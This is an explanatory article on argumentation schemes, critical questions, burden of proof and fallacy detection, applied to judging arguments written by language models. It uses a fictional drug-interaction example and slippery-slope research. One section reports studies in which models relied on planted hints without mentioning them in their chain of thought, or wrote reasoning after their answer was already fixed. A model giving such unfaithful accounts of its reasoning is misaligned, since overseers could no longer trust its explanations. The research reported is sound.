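# Argumentation schemes, critical questions and fallacy detectors as ways of judging AI arguments

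## Presumptive arguments, schemes and fallacies

An argumentation scheme is a recurring pattern of premises and conclusion in everyday reasoning, such as argument from expert opinion or argument from analogy. Each scheme comes with critical questions, and each question tests one condition that arguments of that pattern depend on. Schemes developed largely in response to the older practice of keeping a list of named fallacies and faulting any argument that matches one. Software now applies both methods. Some programs identify schemes and write critical questions, while fallacy detectors decide whether a text contains a fallacy and often name it. Either kind of program can judge arguments written by language models. We need evidence to tell which does it better and whether detectors flag too many good arguments.

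### Three kinds of argument

*Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments* (Walton, 2001) uses a bag of marbles to distinguish deductive, inductive and presumptive reasoning. If a bag contains only red marbles and someone takes one out, it follows deductively that this marble is red, because the premises cannot be true and the conclusion false. If nobody knows what colours are in the bag and someone takes out a red marble, the conclusion that all the marbles in it are red is inductive. A strong inductive argument makes its conclusion probable, but this one is rather weak because it relies on a single marble. If a red marble is lying on the floor next to a bag of red marbles, it presumably came out of the bag. Someone could have put it there to fool people, but the conclusion stands unless a reason to think so turns up.

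The marble on the floor is an example of a presumptive argument, whose conclusion people accept until someone raises a good enough objection. Presumptive arguments are defeasible, meaning that they support their conclusions but further information can overturn them. Inductive arguments are defeasible too, so *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), a sympathetic critique by J. Anthony Blair, notes that defeasibility doesn't distinguish the two. Walton has a better test, based on what it takes to upset the argument. An inductively strong argument stays strong until someone produces evidence against it, such as evidence that the sample was too small. Just asking about the sample doesn't weaken it, whereas asking the right question is enough to suspend a presumptive argument.

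Presumptive arguments can still be strong. Blair thinks Walton overstates how tentative they are, and his counterexample is a prescription for his own arthritic knee. His doctor, an expert on such joints, has examined the knee with an arthroscope and prescribes ibuprofen, in line with standard medical opinion. If Blair has no reason to distrust the doctor and no contraindication applies, he argues, doubting the prescription would be as irrational as doubting a strong inductive conclusion.

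The burden of proof keeps a presumption in place. This burden is the obligation to support a claim or an objection when someone challenges it. On Walton's account, a person who asserts something must defend it on request or withdraw it, while a person who merely assumes something for the sake of discussion has no such obligation. A presumption falls in between, because whoever puts it forward need not prove it but must give it up if the other side disproves it. For example, a court can presume a missing person dead after a prescribed number of years with no evidence that she is alive, so that her estate can be settled. The presumption no longer holds if she turns up alive.

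### How a scheme works

Argument from sign is one of the simplest schemes. It concludes that B is true in a situation because A is true there and A generally indicates B in situations of that kind. For example, if there are bear tracks in the snow, a bear passed this way. The scheme has two critical questions. How strong is the correlation between the sign and what it signifies? Would some other event account for the sign more reliably?

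Another of Walton's examples of the scheme is the argument that a man is biting his nails, so he must be worried about something. It has the same structure as the bear-track argument, but the critical questions show a difference between them. As Blair points out, it takes a bear's paw to make a bear track, whereas people can bite their nails without being worried. So the bear-track argument does well on the first question, unless the tracks were faked, and the nail-biting argument does badly.

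Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, describes the use of a scheme as a dialogue. If an arguer puts forward an argument that fits a scheme and has acceptable premises, the other party should provisionally accept the conclusion. If the other party then asks one of the scheme's critical questions, the burden of proof returns to the arguer, and the argument carries no weight until she answers it satisfactorily. Walton's leading example, argument from expert opinion, has six critical questions, on matters like the expert's field and honesty.

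### Why form does not settle it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry gives a working definition of a fallacy as "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". Textbooks divide fallacies into formal and informal ones. A formal fallacy has an invalid logical pattern. One example, called denying the antecedent, is "If it is raining, the street is wet; it is not raining; so the street is not wet". Informal fallacies, which include misplaced appeals to authority, faulty analogies and plays on an ambiguous word, cannot be identified from the pattern alone.

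An example from the philosopher John Biro shows why. All members of the committee are old Etonians; Fortesque is a member of the committee; so Fortesque is an old Etonian. The argument is deductively valid, with the same form as the stock syllogism that begins "All men are mortal." But if the only way to know the first premise is to check where every member went to school, including Fortesque, the argument assumes its conclusion and so begs the question. If a bylaw admits only old Etonians to the committee, the first premise has independent support, and the same argument is fine without any change in wording.

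Treating every invalid argument as a fallacy also means rejecting a lot of sensible reasoning. The bear-track argument is deductively invalid, as are most good arguments from sign or from expert opinion. The logician Gerald Massey raised a more technical difficulty in 1981. Showing that an argument fits a valid form proves it valid, but showing that it fits an invalid form doesn't prove it invalid, because valid arguments also fit invalid forms. "It is cold and wet, so it is wet" fits the invalid form "p, therefore q" and also the valid form "p and q, therefore q".

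It can also be hard to decide what form an argument has. Walton takes an example from a leading textbook: if the defendant's lawyer is good, the defendant will be acquitted; his lawyer is good; therefore he will be acquitted. The textbook treats this as a valid deduction. Walton thinks the first premise is a rule with exceptions, since the other side may have an even better lawyer, so he reads the argument as presumptive. A formal logician can reply that if the defendant is convicted, the first premise was false but the deduction was still valid. That reply works as far as it goes, but no formula can determine whether the speaker meant a rule without exceptions, so someone still has to decide that from the context.

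### From textbook lists to catalogues of schemes

Lists of fallacies go back to Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*. A second group, arguments with Latin names beginning in *ad*, such as *ad hominem*, descends from John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Irving Copi's influential textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1961) covered eighteen informal fallacies, eleven from the Aristotelian tradition and seven from the *ad* family.

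In the first chapter of *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin criticized how logic textbooks covered the subject. What he called "the standard treatment" was a short chapter or appendix, bound to tradition and almost unconnected to the rest of modern logic. He described it as "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined". He probably overstated how uniform the textbooks were. He presented one definition of a fallacy, an argument that seems valid but is not, as nearly universal, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it had less support than he suggested. Still, his main criticism has held up. Maurice Finocchiaro, another critic, observed that the textbooks contained very few fallacies that anyone had actually committed. In *Textbook treatments of fallacies* (2023), David Hitchcock asked whether six textbooks that had each reached ten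 or more editions had improved on what Hamblin described, and answered "not much".

An alternative already existed when Hamblin wrote. *A Reformulation of the Modes of Reasoning in Argumentation* (Hastings, 1962), a doctoral thesis at Northwestern University that later writers usually date to 1963, set out common types of argument as premises and a conclusion. Each type included a general rule as a premise, which licensed the step to the conclusion, and came with its own critical questions. For many years hardly anyone took this up. Walton adopted the format in a 1996 book on presumptive reasoning. He later counted twenty-six schemes in it, "depending on how you count them", while Blair counted about thirty. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) then compiled sixty-five, nearly all of them from existing literature.

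The schemes draw heavily on the lists of fallacies they were meant to improve on. Walton collected real arguments of the types that textbooks called fallacies, from sources such as newspaper editorials and television news, and worked out case by case which were reasonable and why. He drew the critical questions from those comparisons. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes*, a later survey with the same main title, concede that the catalogue has too many schemes to use easily, that two schemes can seem to fit one argument, and that students often cannot tell them apart.

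### Two ways of judging an argument

A judge using a fallacy checklist compares a text with a list of named errors and counts any match as a fault. In 1878 the logician Alfred Sidgwick proposed an ambitious version of this method, a kind of sieve for arguments. The top would catch fallacies of ambiguity and irrelevance, the lower levels would catch faulty deductions and inductions, and any argument that passed through the whole sieve would count as logically good. A judge using argumentation schemes first identifies the argument's pattern, then checks whether the argument meets the conditions for that pattern.

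In the missing person example, "Nobody has any evidence that she is alive, so we should treat her as dead" is an argument from ignorance, which is on the traditional list of fallacies. A checklist that works by resemblance will flag it. Someone using the scheme will ask how long she has been gone, how thoroughly anyone has looked and whether there has been any sign of her. If she has been gone for years and a thorough search has found no sign of her, the argument is a reasonable presumption of the sort courts rely on. If nobody has looked, it is a bad argument, and the person assessing it can say exactly what it lacks.

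Schemes also have a drawback, because the text of an argument mostly doesn't answer their critical questions. Unlike a checklist, which needs only the text, a scheme requires facts about the world or an arguer who is available to reply.

Neither method covers everything. There are probably too many ways of reasoning badly to list, so an argument can pass through Sidgwick's sieve and still be poor. Walton himself held that some traditional fallacies, such as equivocation (using a word in two senses) and begging the question, are not misuses of any scheme, so a judge still needs something like the old list to catch them.

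### What there is to judge in a language model's case

A human arguer usually provides one text to assess. A language model may provide an answer, a chain of thought (reasoning it writes out step by step before answering) and, if asked, a justification afterwards. The experiments in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) separate the chain of thought from the justification. To get the justification, the researchers ask the model to defend its existing answer without changing it.

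Critical questions and fallacy labels can apply to any of these texts, just as they apply to a newspaper column. They test whether the stated reasons support the conclusion. Evidence is mixed on whether those reasons played any part in how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the prompt, and models frequently based their answers on the hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. The review also cites work in which models kept writing out reasoning long after their answer was fixed. It notes, however, that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

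*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found more reason to trust models' explanations of themselves. In the study, some models predicted how others would behave, with and without seeing the others' explanations. The explanations helped for every model, and for the best of them they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But an explanation can sound right without being faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models managed this more often. One style of prompt brought the edits closer to the evidence that humans would point to, but made them less faithful to the model's actual decisions. A justification that survives every critical question is therefore a reason to accept a model's claim, but finding out how the model arrived at the claim needs a different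 test.

### How to score a detector

An argument that commits no fallacy counts as sound for the purpose of scoring detectors. (Benchmarks label such arguments "valid" or "none", and neither label means deductively valid.) A detector can go wrong by flagging a sound argument, which is a false positive, or by missing a fallacious one, which is a false negative. Suppose one runs on 1,000 arguments, with these invented results:

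| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Google's machine-learning course gives the standard definitions. Recall is the share of fallacious arguments that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound arguments that it flags, 180 out of 900, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged arguments that are fallacious, 80 out of 260, or about 31%. More than two thirds of this detector's flags are therefore wrong, even though it flags only 20% of sound arguments.

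Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this. The detector gets 800 of 1,000 right, which is 80%, but a program that never flagged anything would get 90%. Many papers report F1 instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

That comes to about 0.44 here. F1 is more informative than accuracy when one class is rare, but it does not count the 720 sound arguments that the detector correctly left unflagged.

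Precision also depends on the mix of arguments. If the same detector checks 500 fallacious and 500 sound arguments, with recall still at 80% and the false-positive rate still at 20%, it flags 400 of the fallacious ones and 100 of the sound ones. Its precision rises to 80%, even though the detector hasn't improved. If most ordinary arguments are sound, precision can therefore be far higher on a balanced benchmark than in ordinary writing. The false-positive rate doesn't depend on the mix in this way, but a test set made up entirely of fallacies can't measure it, because that requires sound arguments.

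## How critical questions test an appeal to expert opinion

Suppose a woman who takes pelandin, a blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether she can also take rovazole, an antifungal. The chatbot replies that rovazole makes pelandin build up to a dangerous level in the blood, because Joan Pettifer, a clinical pharmacologist, says so. (Pettifer and both drugs are fictional.) The reply is an argument from expert opinion. In roughly the wording that Walton settled on in 1997, this scheme has two premises and a conclusion, where E is the expert, S is a subject and A is a statement:

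- Major premise: E is an expert in S, and A belongs to S.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: it is plausible that A is true.

Here E is Pettifer, S is clinical pharmacology, and A is the statement that rovazole makes pelandin build up to a dangerous level. Deciding whether the woman should avoid taking the two together would require a separate argument about her health and her alternatives.

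Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, compares several wordings of the scheme. His 1989 version has a separate premise that the statement A belongs to the field S. Another version adds the conditional premise that if an expert in S asserts a statement belonging to S, the statement is true. Walton means this as a rule with exceptions, so the argument remains defeasible. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, objects that writers on the scheme take the reliability of expert judgement for granted, although experiments often find that experts do no better than novices or chance. Critical questions can't fully answer this objection, because they test a particular expert rather than expertise in general.

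### Putting the six questions to the chatbot

Walton attaches six critical questions to the scheme:

1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: does E's expertise cover the field that A is in?
3. Opinion: what did E actually say, and does it imply A?
4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does A agree with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does E have evidence for the claim?

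Applying the critical questions requires a named expert. Walton lists failure to name the source among the most common faults in everyday appeals to expert opinion. If the chatbot had written only that experts advise against the combination, the woman could have checked almost nothing.

The expertise question has a good answer if Pettifer has run a hospital's drug-interaction service for twenty years, and the conclusion then keeps all its support. If she qualified last summer and has never worked with either drug, both premises may still be true, since a newly qualified pharmacologist is still a pharmacologist, but her word is a weaker reason to accept A.

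The chatbot might answer the field question by saying that Pettifer studies how the liver breaks down drugs, which is what A is about. If Pettifer turns out to design tablet coatings instead, the major premise is false and the argument fails. A could still be true, but the woman has no more reason to believe it than before she asked.

The opinion question is what Pettifer actually said. If the chatbot can cite an interview in which she says that rovazole makes pelandin build up dangerously, the minor premise holds. If she said only that the two drugs might interact, the premise is false, but the interview still supports the weaker conclusion that they might. If the chatbot made the quotation up, the argument supports neither conclusion.

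Now suppose the woman asks whether Pettifer is trustworthy. If Pettifer declares her funding and nobody has caught her misreporting a result, the conclusion stands. If she takes undeclared fees from the maker of a rival antifungal, both premises are still true, since she is an expert in the right field and did make the claim. But the conclusion loses much of its support, because she had a motive to make the claim whether or not it was true.

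If the standard reference works contain the same warning as Pettifer's, the consistency question does not weaken the argument. If most pharmacologists who have studied the two drugs found no interaction, the woman has reason to doubt Pettifer's judgement and to think that A is false.

In *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, Godden and Walton (2007) explain the backup evidence question as a check on whether the expert has looked into the matter or is just giving an opinion. The answer would be good if Pettifer had measured pelandin in the blood of 24 volunteers before and after they took rovazole, and bad if she was talking to a caller on a radio programme and had never studied the combination. The bad answer removes the support for A, but it gives no reason to think that the drugs are safe together.

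### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. An undercutting defeater removes the premises' support for the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. In Pollock's example, someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The object may well be red, but a white object would look red in that light too, so its appearance no longer supports her conclusion.

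Pettifer's undeclared fees are an undercutter. They leave the woman with no more evidence than she started with, so she needs another source. A trial that measured pelandin levels and found no change would be a rebuttal. She would then have evidence on both sides and need to decide which is stronger.

Godden and Walton connect the questions to a general standard, under which a good argument has premises that are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The field and opinion questions test whether the two stated premises are acceptable, and the other four test whether they are sufficient. A bad answer on expertise, trustworthiness or backup evidence undercuts the argument, and a bad answer on consistency can also rebut it.

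Verheij (2003), in *Dialectical argumentation with argumentation schemes*, instead sorts critical questions by their function. Some concern whether a stated premise is true. Some point to an exception, where the scheme should not be used even though its premises are true. Others state a condition for using the scheme, which later writers call an assumption. The rest point to other arguments for or against the same conclusion.

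One of his examples, from criminal law, shows how a condition differs from an exception. If someone has committed a crime that carries a prison term, a court can imprison them for up to the maximum term. A condition for arguing this way is that the person has come before a qualified criminal judge. An exception is that circumstances beyond the person's control justified the act.

Verheij considers questions about stated premises redundant, because every argument needs true premises. Looking for other arguments about the conclusion is also good practice with any scheme. On this view, the field and opinion questions add nothing to the premises, and the consistency question is mostly a reminder to look for other evidence.

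He also gives undercutting an exact form. In his logic, DefLog, the step from a premise to a conclusion is itself a statement, so another statement can defeat it. For example, a witness's testimony may imply that a suspect is guilty. If the witness is unreliable, this defeats the statement that the testimony implies guilt. The witness did testify, and other evidence may still show that the suspect is guilty, but the testimony no longer supports that conclusion.

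### Who has to answer

On the standard account, asking any critical question returns the burden of proof to the arguer. One challenge to this account came from a problem with diagrams. In 2001 Chris Reed, who had helped develop a program for drawing arguments, asked Walton whether the diagrams could show critical questions as statements. As Walton recalls, he couldn't see how. Some questions defeat an argument as soon as someone asks them, but others have no effect until someone supports them with evidence.

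*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) calls the two possible rules the shifting burden theory and the backup evidence theory. Neither works for every question. If asking were always enough, the woman could suspend any expert opinion just by typing out the list of questions, and then ask sub-questions once the chatbot had answered. If she always needed evidence, the chatbot could rely on Pettifer having data without ever producing any, since the woman can hardly show that no data exist.

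Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*, therefore divide the critical questions into two groups. Anyone who appeals to an expert assumes that the expert is credible, works in the right field, said something that implies the claim and had evidence for it. The appeal makes little sense without these assumptions, so merely asking about them weakens it. However, a critic who questions the expert's trustworthiness must produce evidence of dishonesty or bias, and a critic who questions whether the claim is consistent with what other experts say must report what they said and show that it conflicts.

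Godden and Walton argue that the burden also depends on how someone asks. They are responding to the philosopher Robert Pinto, who pointed out that an arguer can often answer a critical question in a few words, without adding any information. If the woman only asks whether Pettifer is reliable, she has no burden, and the chatbot might reply, "As far as I know, yes. Do you know of a problem?" On their account this answer restores the presumption, and the woman now has to show what is wrong with it. But if she asks, "Isn't Pettifer in the pay of a rival company?", her question contains a claim, and she has to support it.

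Pinto drew the stronger conclusion that critical questions only show a critic where counter-evidence might lie, and that asking them has no force of its own. The questions do help with that search, and Macagno and colleagues recommend the list to critics who have no counter-argument ready. But Godden and Walton maintain that a question can also suspend an argument until the arguer answers it. Sometimes the question alone is enough, because the arguer realises that she has overlooked something.

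Their account fits ordinary conversation, but it would be hard to turn into a rule for a program, because "Is she reliable?" can be an innocent question or an accusation, and the words don't show which.

### Assigning the burden by type of premise

The Carneades model, which takes its name from an ancient Greek sceptic, doesn't depend on tone. Gordon and Walton, in *The Carneades Argumentation Framework*, introduced the 2006 version, in which critical questions become extra premises of the argument and the type of each premise determines who must support it. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then it needs support too. An exception counts against the argument only if someone supports it. (The 2006 version said "presumption" instead of "assumption". The 2007 version dropped that word because in law merely questioning a presumption,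 such as the presumption of innocence, isn't enough to overturn it.)

Verheij's model does not distinguish ordinary premises from assumptions. This distinction arises only in a dialogue, where one side may not have spoken yet. Gordon and colleagues illustrate it with Dutch civil law. A plaintiff who says that he made an offer and the defendant accepted it has described a contract, but he must support those claims with evidence even if the defendant stays silent. If he produces witnesses and the defendant still says nothing, the court must accept his account.

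In their version of the expert-opinion scheme, the two stated premises are ordinary ones, and they cover the field and opinion questions. "E is a credible expert" and "A is based on evidence" are assumptions. "E is not reliable" and "A is not consistent with the testimony of other experts" are exceptions. Whether a premise holds depends on its type and on what has happened to it in the dialogue so far:

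| Type of premise | Stated | Questioned | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Holds if supported | Holds if supported | Holds | Fails |
| Assumption | Holds | Holds if supported | Holds | Fails |
| Exception | Holds unless supported | Holds unless supported | Fails | Holds |

In the last row, the exception "Pettifer is not reliable" holds as a premise unless somebody establishes that she is unreliable. If they do, both the premise and the argument fail.

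A statement is "supported" when the arguments put forward so far meet its proof standard, which is the amount of support that the setting requires. One fairly strict standard, dialectical validity, requires at least one defensible argument for the statement and none against it. An argument is defensible if all its premises hold. The conclusion is acceptable in the model when it meets its own proof standard.

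### Running the example

The standard throughout is dialectical validity. The woman first reads Pettifer's university profile and the interview, and she accepts both ordinary premises. The assumptions hold because nobody has questioned them, and nobody has supported an exception, so the argument is defensible. Since there is also no argument against A, A is acceptable.

She then asks whether Pettifer has any evidence, and the chatbot doesn't reply. In Gordon and colleagues' version of the scheme, "Pettifer has evidence" is an assumption, so it needs support once she questions it. It has none, so it fails, and the argument is no longer defensible and A is no longer acceptable. This doesn't make A false, since nobody has argued for the opposite.

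Suppose a designer reclassifies the question, so that the extra premise is the exception "Pettifer has no evidence". The woman asks the same question and the chatbot again doesn't answer. But nobody has argued that Pettifer lacks evidence, so the exception doesn't apply, and A remains acceptable.

The dialogue can continue. The chatbot cites Pettifer's trial with 24 volunteers, and the woman accepts that it took place. She replies with a later talk in which Pettifer said she had been going on her memory of a single patient, and the chatbot accepts that too. Finally, the woman discovers that the trial tested a different antifungal, which removes the chatbot's argument that Pettifer has evidence. The verdicts on A are as follows:

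| Latest move | Evidence as an assumption | Evidence as an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Woman accepts both ordinary premises | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Woman asks about evidence and gets no reply | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| Chatbot cites the trial | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Woman cites the talk | Not acceptable | Acceptable |
| Woman shows that the trial tested another drug | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |

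The classification changes the verdict twice, first when neither side has offered anything to show whether Pettifer had evidence, and again when both sides have a defensible argument. Under dialectical validity, a conflict between defensible arguments goes against whoever has the burden of proof. The chatbot has that burden if the evidence is classed as an assumption, and the woman has it if the lack of evidence is classed as an exception. By the end, all the remaining evidence is on the woman's side, so the classification makes no difference.

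Under the weakest proof standard, a scintilla of evidence, a statement needs only one defensible argument in its favour, however many there are against it. Applying that standard to the claims about Pettifer's evidence reverses both verdicts reached after the woman cites the talk. The chatbot's trial is then enough to establish the assumption despite the talk. If the premise is instead classified as an exception, the talk is enough to establish the exception despite the trial. So the type of premise alone doesn't determine who wins once both sides have produced evidence.

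A rebuttal is an argument against A itself. For example, the woman might cite another pharmacologist who says that rovazole leaves pelandin levels unchanged. If the premises of her argument hold, A fails the dialectical validity standard, even if nothing is wrong with Pettifer. Under another standard, called best argument, A passes if Pettifer's argument has priority over hers. The model doesn't determine which argument has priority, so someone has to decide that.

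### How much evidence is enough

Law has a similar pair of rules. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point, and the burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if that evidence doesn't convince. In Carneades, the type of premise determines which side has the burden of production. A later change of proof standard can determine which side has the burden of persuasion, and sometimes it is the other side.

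Gordon and colleagues use a California murder trial as an example. Self-defence is an exception, so the defendant must first produce some evidence of it, such as a witness who says the victim attacked him with a knife. The prosecution then has to persuade the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence. Suppose the prosecution calls a witness who says the defendant had time to run away, and neither testimony is stronger than the other. The claim of self-defence stands in the criminal trial, but it would fail in a civil case over the same killing, because there the defendant would have the burden of persuasion.

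Legal theorists disagree about how much evidence should be needed to overturn a presumption. Walton and Gordon discuss a case from an evidence textbook in which a man fell on a building's stairs, and the owner says she had posted him a letter warning that the lights there were broken. The law presumes that a properly posted letter arrived, but the man says he checks his mail every day and is sure he never got it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory, his word is enough to let a jury set the presumption aside, while under the rival theory he has to show that the letter more likely than not never reached him.

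One criticism of Verheij's model is that it fixes how much support exceptions and conditions need. The slightest argument for an exception can defeat the original argument, while a condition needs support even if nobody has questioned it. Carneades is more flexible because it leaves the standard open, but someone has to set that standard before the model can evaluate an argument.

Someone also has to choose each question's type, and the list of questions doesn't always settle the choice. Walton puts sub-questions about whether the expert is biased or honest under the expertise question, but his paper with Gordon puts honesty and objectivity under trustworthiness. Carneades treats expertise as an assumption and trustworthiness as an exception, so the heading determines whether the woman needs evidence before her doubt about Pettifer's bias has any effect. Godden and Walton had similar trouble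 classifying the critical questions for practical reasoning, the scheme that goes from a goal to an action. Each question matches a stated premise, which suggests that asking it should be enough, but a critic can also use any of them to make an objection that needs evidence.

Gordon and colleagues say the choice is a matter of policy for each domain. They give the burden of production to the party with better access to the evidence. They treat unreliability as an exception because it is easier to find one instance of it than to prove there have been none. Between a patient and a chatbot, this rule may put the burden on the chatbot, because one with a search tool can go through retraction notices and declarations of interest much faster than the patient can. If Pettifer's reliability were treated as an assumption, asking about it would suspend the conclusion until the chatbot had reported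 what it found.

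## When slippery slopes, personal attacks and appeals to popularity are fallacies

An argument can do badly on a critical question without being a fallacy. If Pettifer had tested only three patients, the chatbot's appeal to her would be weak, but it would be harsh to call it a fallacy. Walton reserves the word for the serious misuse of a scheme that is legitimate elsewhere, or for a serious breach of proper procedure in a dialogue. An incidental slip doesn't count. A false premise on its own doesn't count either, because a fallacy is a fault in the step from premises to conclusion.

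In *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, Walton (2010) separates errors, called paralogisms, from tricks, called sophisms. In a paralogism, the arguer overlooks a requirement of the scheme, such as by citing an expert from the wrong field. In a sophism, the arguer uses the scheme as an unfair tactic against the other party. Suppose a woman cites medical opinion, a man asks what evidence it rests on, and she replies, "Are you a doctor?" He isn't, but her reply treats deferring to experts as a rule without exceptions and leaves him no way to question her. A judge needs a record of the exchange to spot a sophism, since the opening argument may have been good.

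### Why a bad argument can look good

Walton's explanation of why people fall for fallacies starts from heuristics, which are quick rules of thumb. Using them is not a mistake in itself. For example, a doctor can sort heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three questions. Patients with systolic blood pressure below 91 are high risk. Of the rest, those under 62.5 years old are low risk, and for older patients the risk depends on whether the heart is beating more than 100 times a minute. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues report that this method is more accurate than some much more complex statistical methods.

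Walton suggests that many schemes have a shortcut version, which he calls a parascheme. For the argument from ignorance, the parascheme is "nobody knows A to be true, so A is false". The full scheme adds the premise that if A were true, somebody would know it. In the missing person example, somebody who has hardly looked for her skips this premise but can use the same words as a thorough searcher, and the bad argument looks good because the shortcut usually works.

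Even an argument that follows the full scheme can have a false conclusion. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, got through security checks that should have exposed him. Anyone who concluded that he was loyal because the checks were thorough was wrong, but did not commit a fallacy.

Walton offers this explanation as a hypothesis and supports it with examples, not experiments. It accounts fairly well for why fallacies are appealing, but it doesn't settle how careless a jump has to be before it becomes a fallacy.

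### The parts of a slippery slope

A slippery slope argument opposes a first step because it would lead, through further steps, to a terrible outcome. It is a special case of the argument from negative consequences, which people use whenever they read the side effects on a medicine bottle. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) complains that students tend to apply the slippery slope label to any argument from negative consequences. In his view, a slippery slope differs from the others because it involves a loss of control somewhere along the way.

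His main example is a father, Bob, who warns his daughter Alice not to try heroin even once. Walton's scheme has six premises, but they come down to four parts, and each invites a question:

| Part | Bob's argument | Question |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Alice is thinking of trying heroin once | Is this really the step she is considering? |
| Intermediate steps | The pleasure makes her take it again, and her body comes to need more | How likely is each step once the earlier ones have happened? |
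| Loss of control | At some point withdrawal symptoms make it too hard to stop | What would keep her from stopping before then? |
| Bad outcome | She loses her health, her family or her life | How bad is it, and would it happen anyway? |

Nobody can tell Alice in advance at which dose she will lose control. Walton calls this uncertain stretch the gray zone, and Bob objects to the first dose because of it. If she knew she could stop safely up to the tenth dose, she could take nine. The argument also needs something that pushes her from one step to the next, which Walton calls a driver. Here the drivers are pleasure at first and withdrawal symptoms later.

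Precedent can also drive a slippery slope. In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered the conviction of Gregory Lee Johnson, who had burned an American flag at a political protest. Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid this could also forbid burning state flags, copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. He argued that judges deciding which symbols were special would end up imposing their own political preferences. This slope depends on courts treating similar cases alike, so the best reply would be a principled reason to stop at a particular point.

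Most slippery slope arguments leave out the intermediate steps. When Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people in 2015, to prevent a group of inherited diseases, opponents called it the first step towards "designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure doesn't mean automatically approving others. Walton considers this a stalemate. The opponents still had to say what the intermediate steps were. But *The Economist* denied only that further steps were automatic, and a slope can be worrying if they are merely likely. A fallacy checklist would probably label the opponents' argument a fallacy. With the argumentation scheme, a judge can instead identify which premises are missing and ask for them.

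Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, finds no consensus on how to define a slippery slope or on how many types there are. One rival definition requires people to come to accept an outcome that they now reject. On that definition, legalising cannabis could start a slope towards legal heroin if it softened attitudes to hard drugs. Bob's warning would not clearly qualify, because Alice could ruin her life without ever coming to accept that outcome.

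### How a chain of steps weakens

Suppose a slope has five steps after the first, and each has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones have happened. The probability that all five happen is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

If each step instead has a probability of 0.6, the probability of the whole chain is about 0.08. A listener who accepts each step in turn can easily miss how unlikely the whole chain is, because every step is more likely than not.

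Loss of control makes a chain stronger. If the first two steps each have a probability of 0.6, but the last three each have a probability of 0.95 because nobody can stop by then, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.31, roughly four times what it would be with 0.6 at every step. The number of steps alone doesn't show how weak a chain is. Five steps at 0.9 are together as likely as a single step at 0.59, so an arguer doesn't weaken her argument by spelling out the steps in more detail.

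The first step must also make the outcome more likely. If the outcome has a 50% chance whether or not anyone takes the first step, that risk is no reason to avoid the step.

A slippery slope argument can be good even when the outcome is unlikely, if the outcome is bad enough. Suppose the first step has a benefit of 10 units, and the outcome has a harm of 100 and can't happen without that step. If the probability of the outcome is 0.59, the expected harm is 59, and the step is a bad idea. If the probability is 0.08, the expected harm is about 8, so the step is worth taking. But if the harm were 200, the expected harm would be about 16, and even the weaker chain would be a reason to refuse. It would be fallacious to present an outcome with an 8% chance as inevitable.

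### When people find slopes convincing

Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, tested what makes people accept these arguments. In their first experiment, people rated a slope as stronger when its outcome was more probable. In the next two, when the two ends of a slope were similar, people were more likely to put them in the same category and also found the argument stronger. In the last experiment, people's ratings of strength were related to their confidence about the categories, and how closely depended on how similar the two ends were.

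The same researchers had published two earlier experiments. In *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), sixty psychology students each rated four arguments from 0 to 10. One was that legal voluntary euthanasia would lead to "medical murder". Some students read that doctors would find it hard to draw up clear guidelines, which made the outcome seem likely, while others read that most hospital patients were unconcerned. In other versions the outcome was milder, and patients only felt that their lives were less worthwhile. Across the four topics, students gave higher ratings when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse, as they should if they were weighing the harm by its probability.

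The other experiment used an invented rule that protects Finnish land if it has an unusually high number of large animal species. Students learned that areas with 224 and 259 species qualified and that areas with 114 and 149 did not. They then decided whether an area with 179 should qualify. When they had also read that an area with 194 species qualified, 11 out of 15 said the area with 179 should too. When the additional qualifying area had 218 species instead, none out of 15 did. The number 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218.

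Two more groups of 15 instead read a slippery slope argument that protecting the extra area would lead to protecting the area with 179 species. They found it more convincing when the extra area had 194 species, with an average rating of 4 compared with 2.6.

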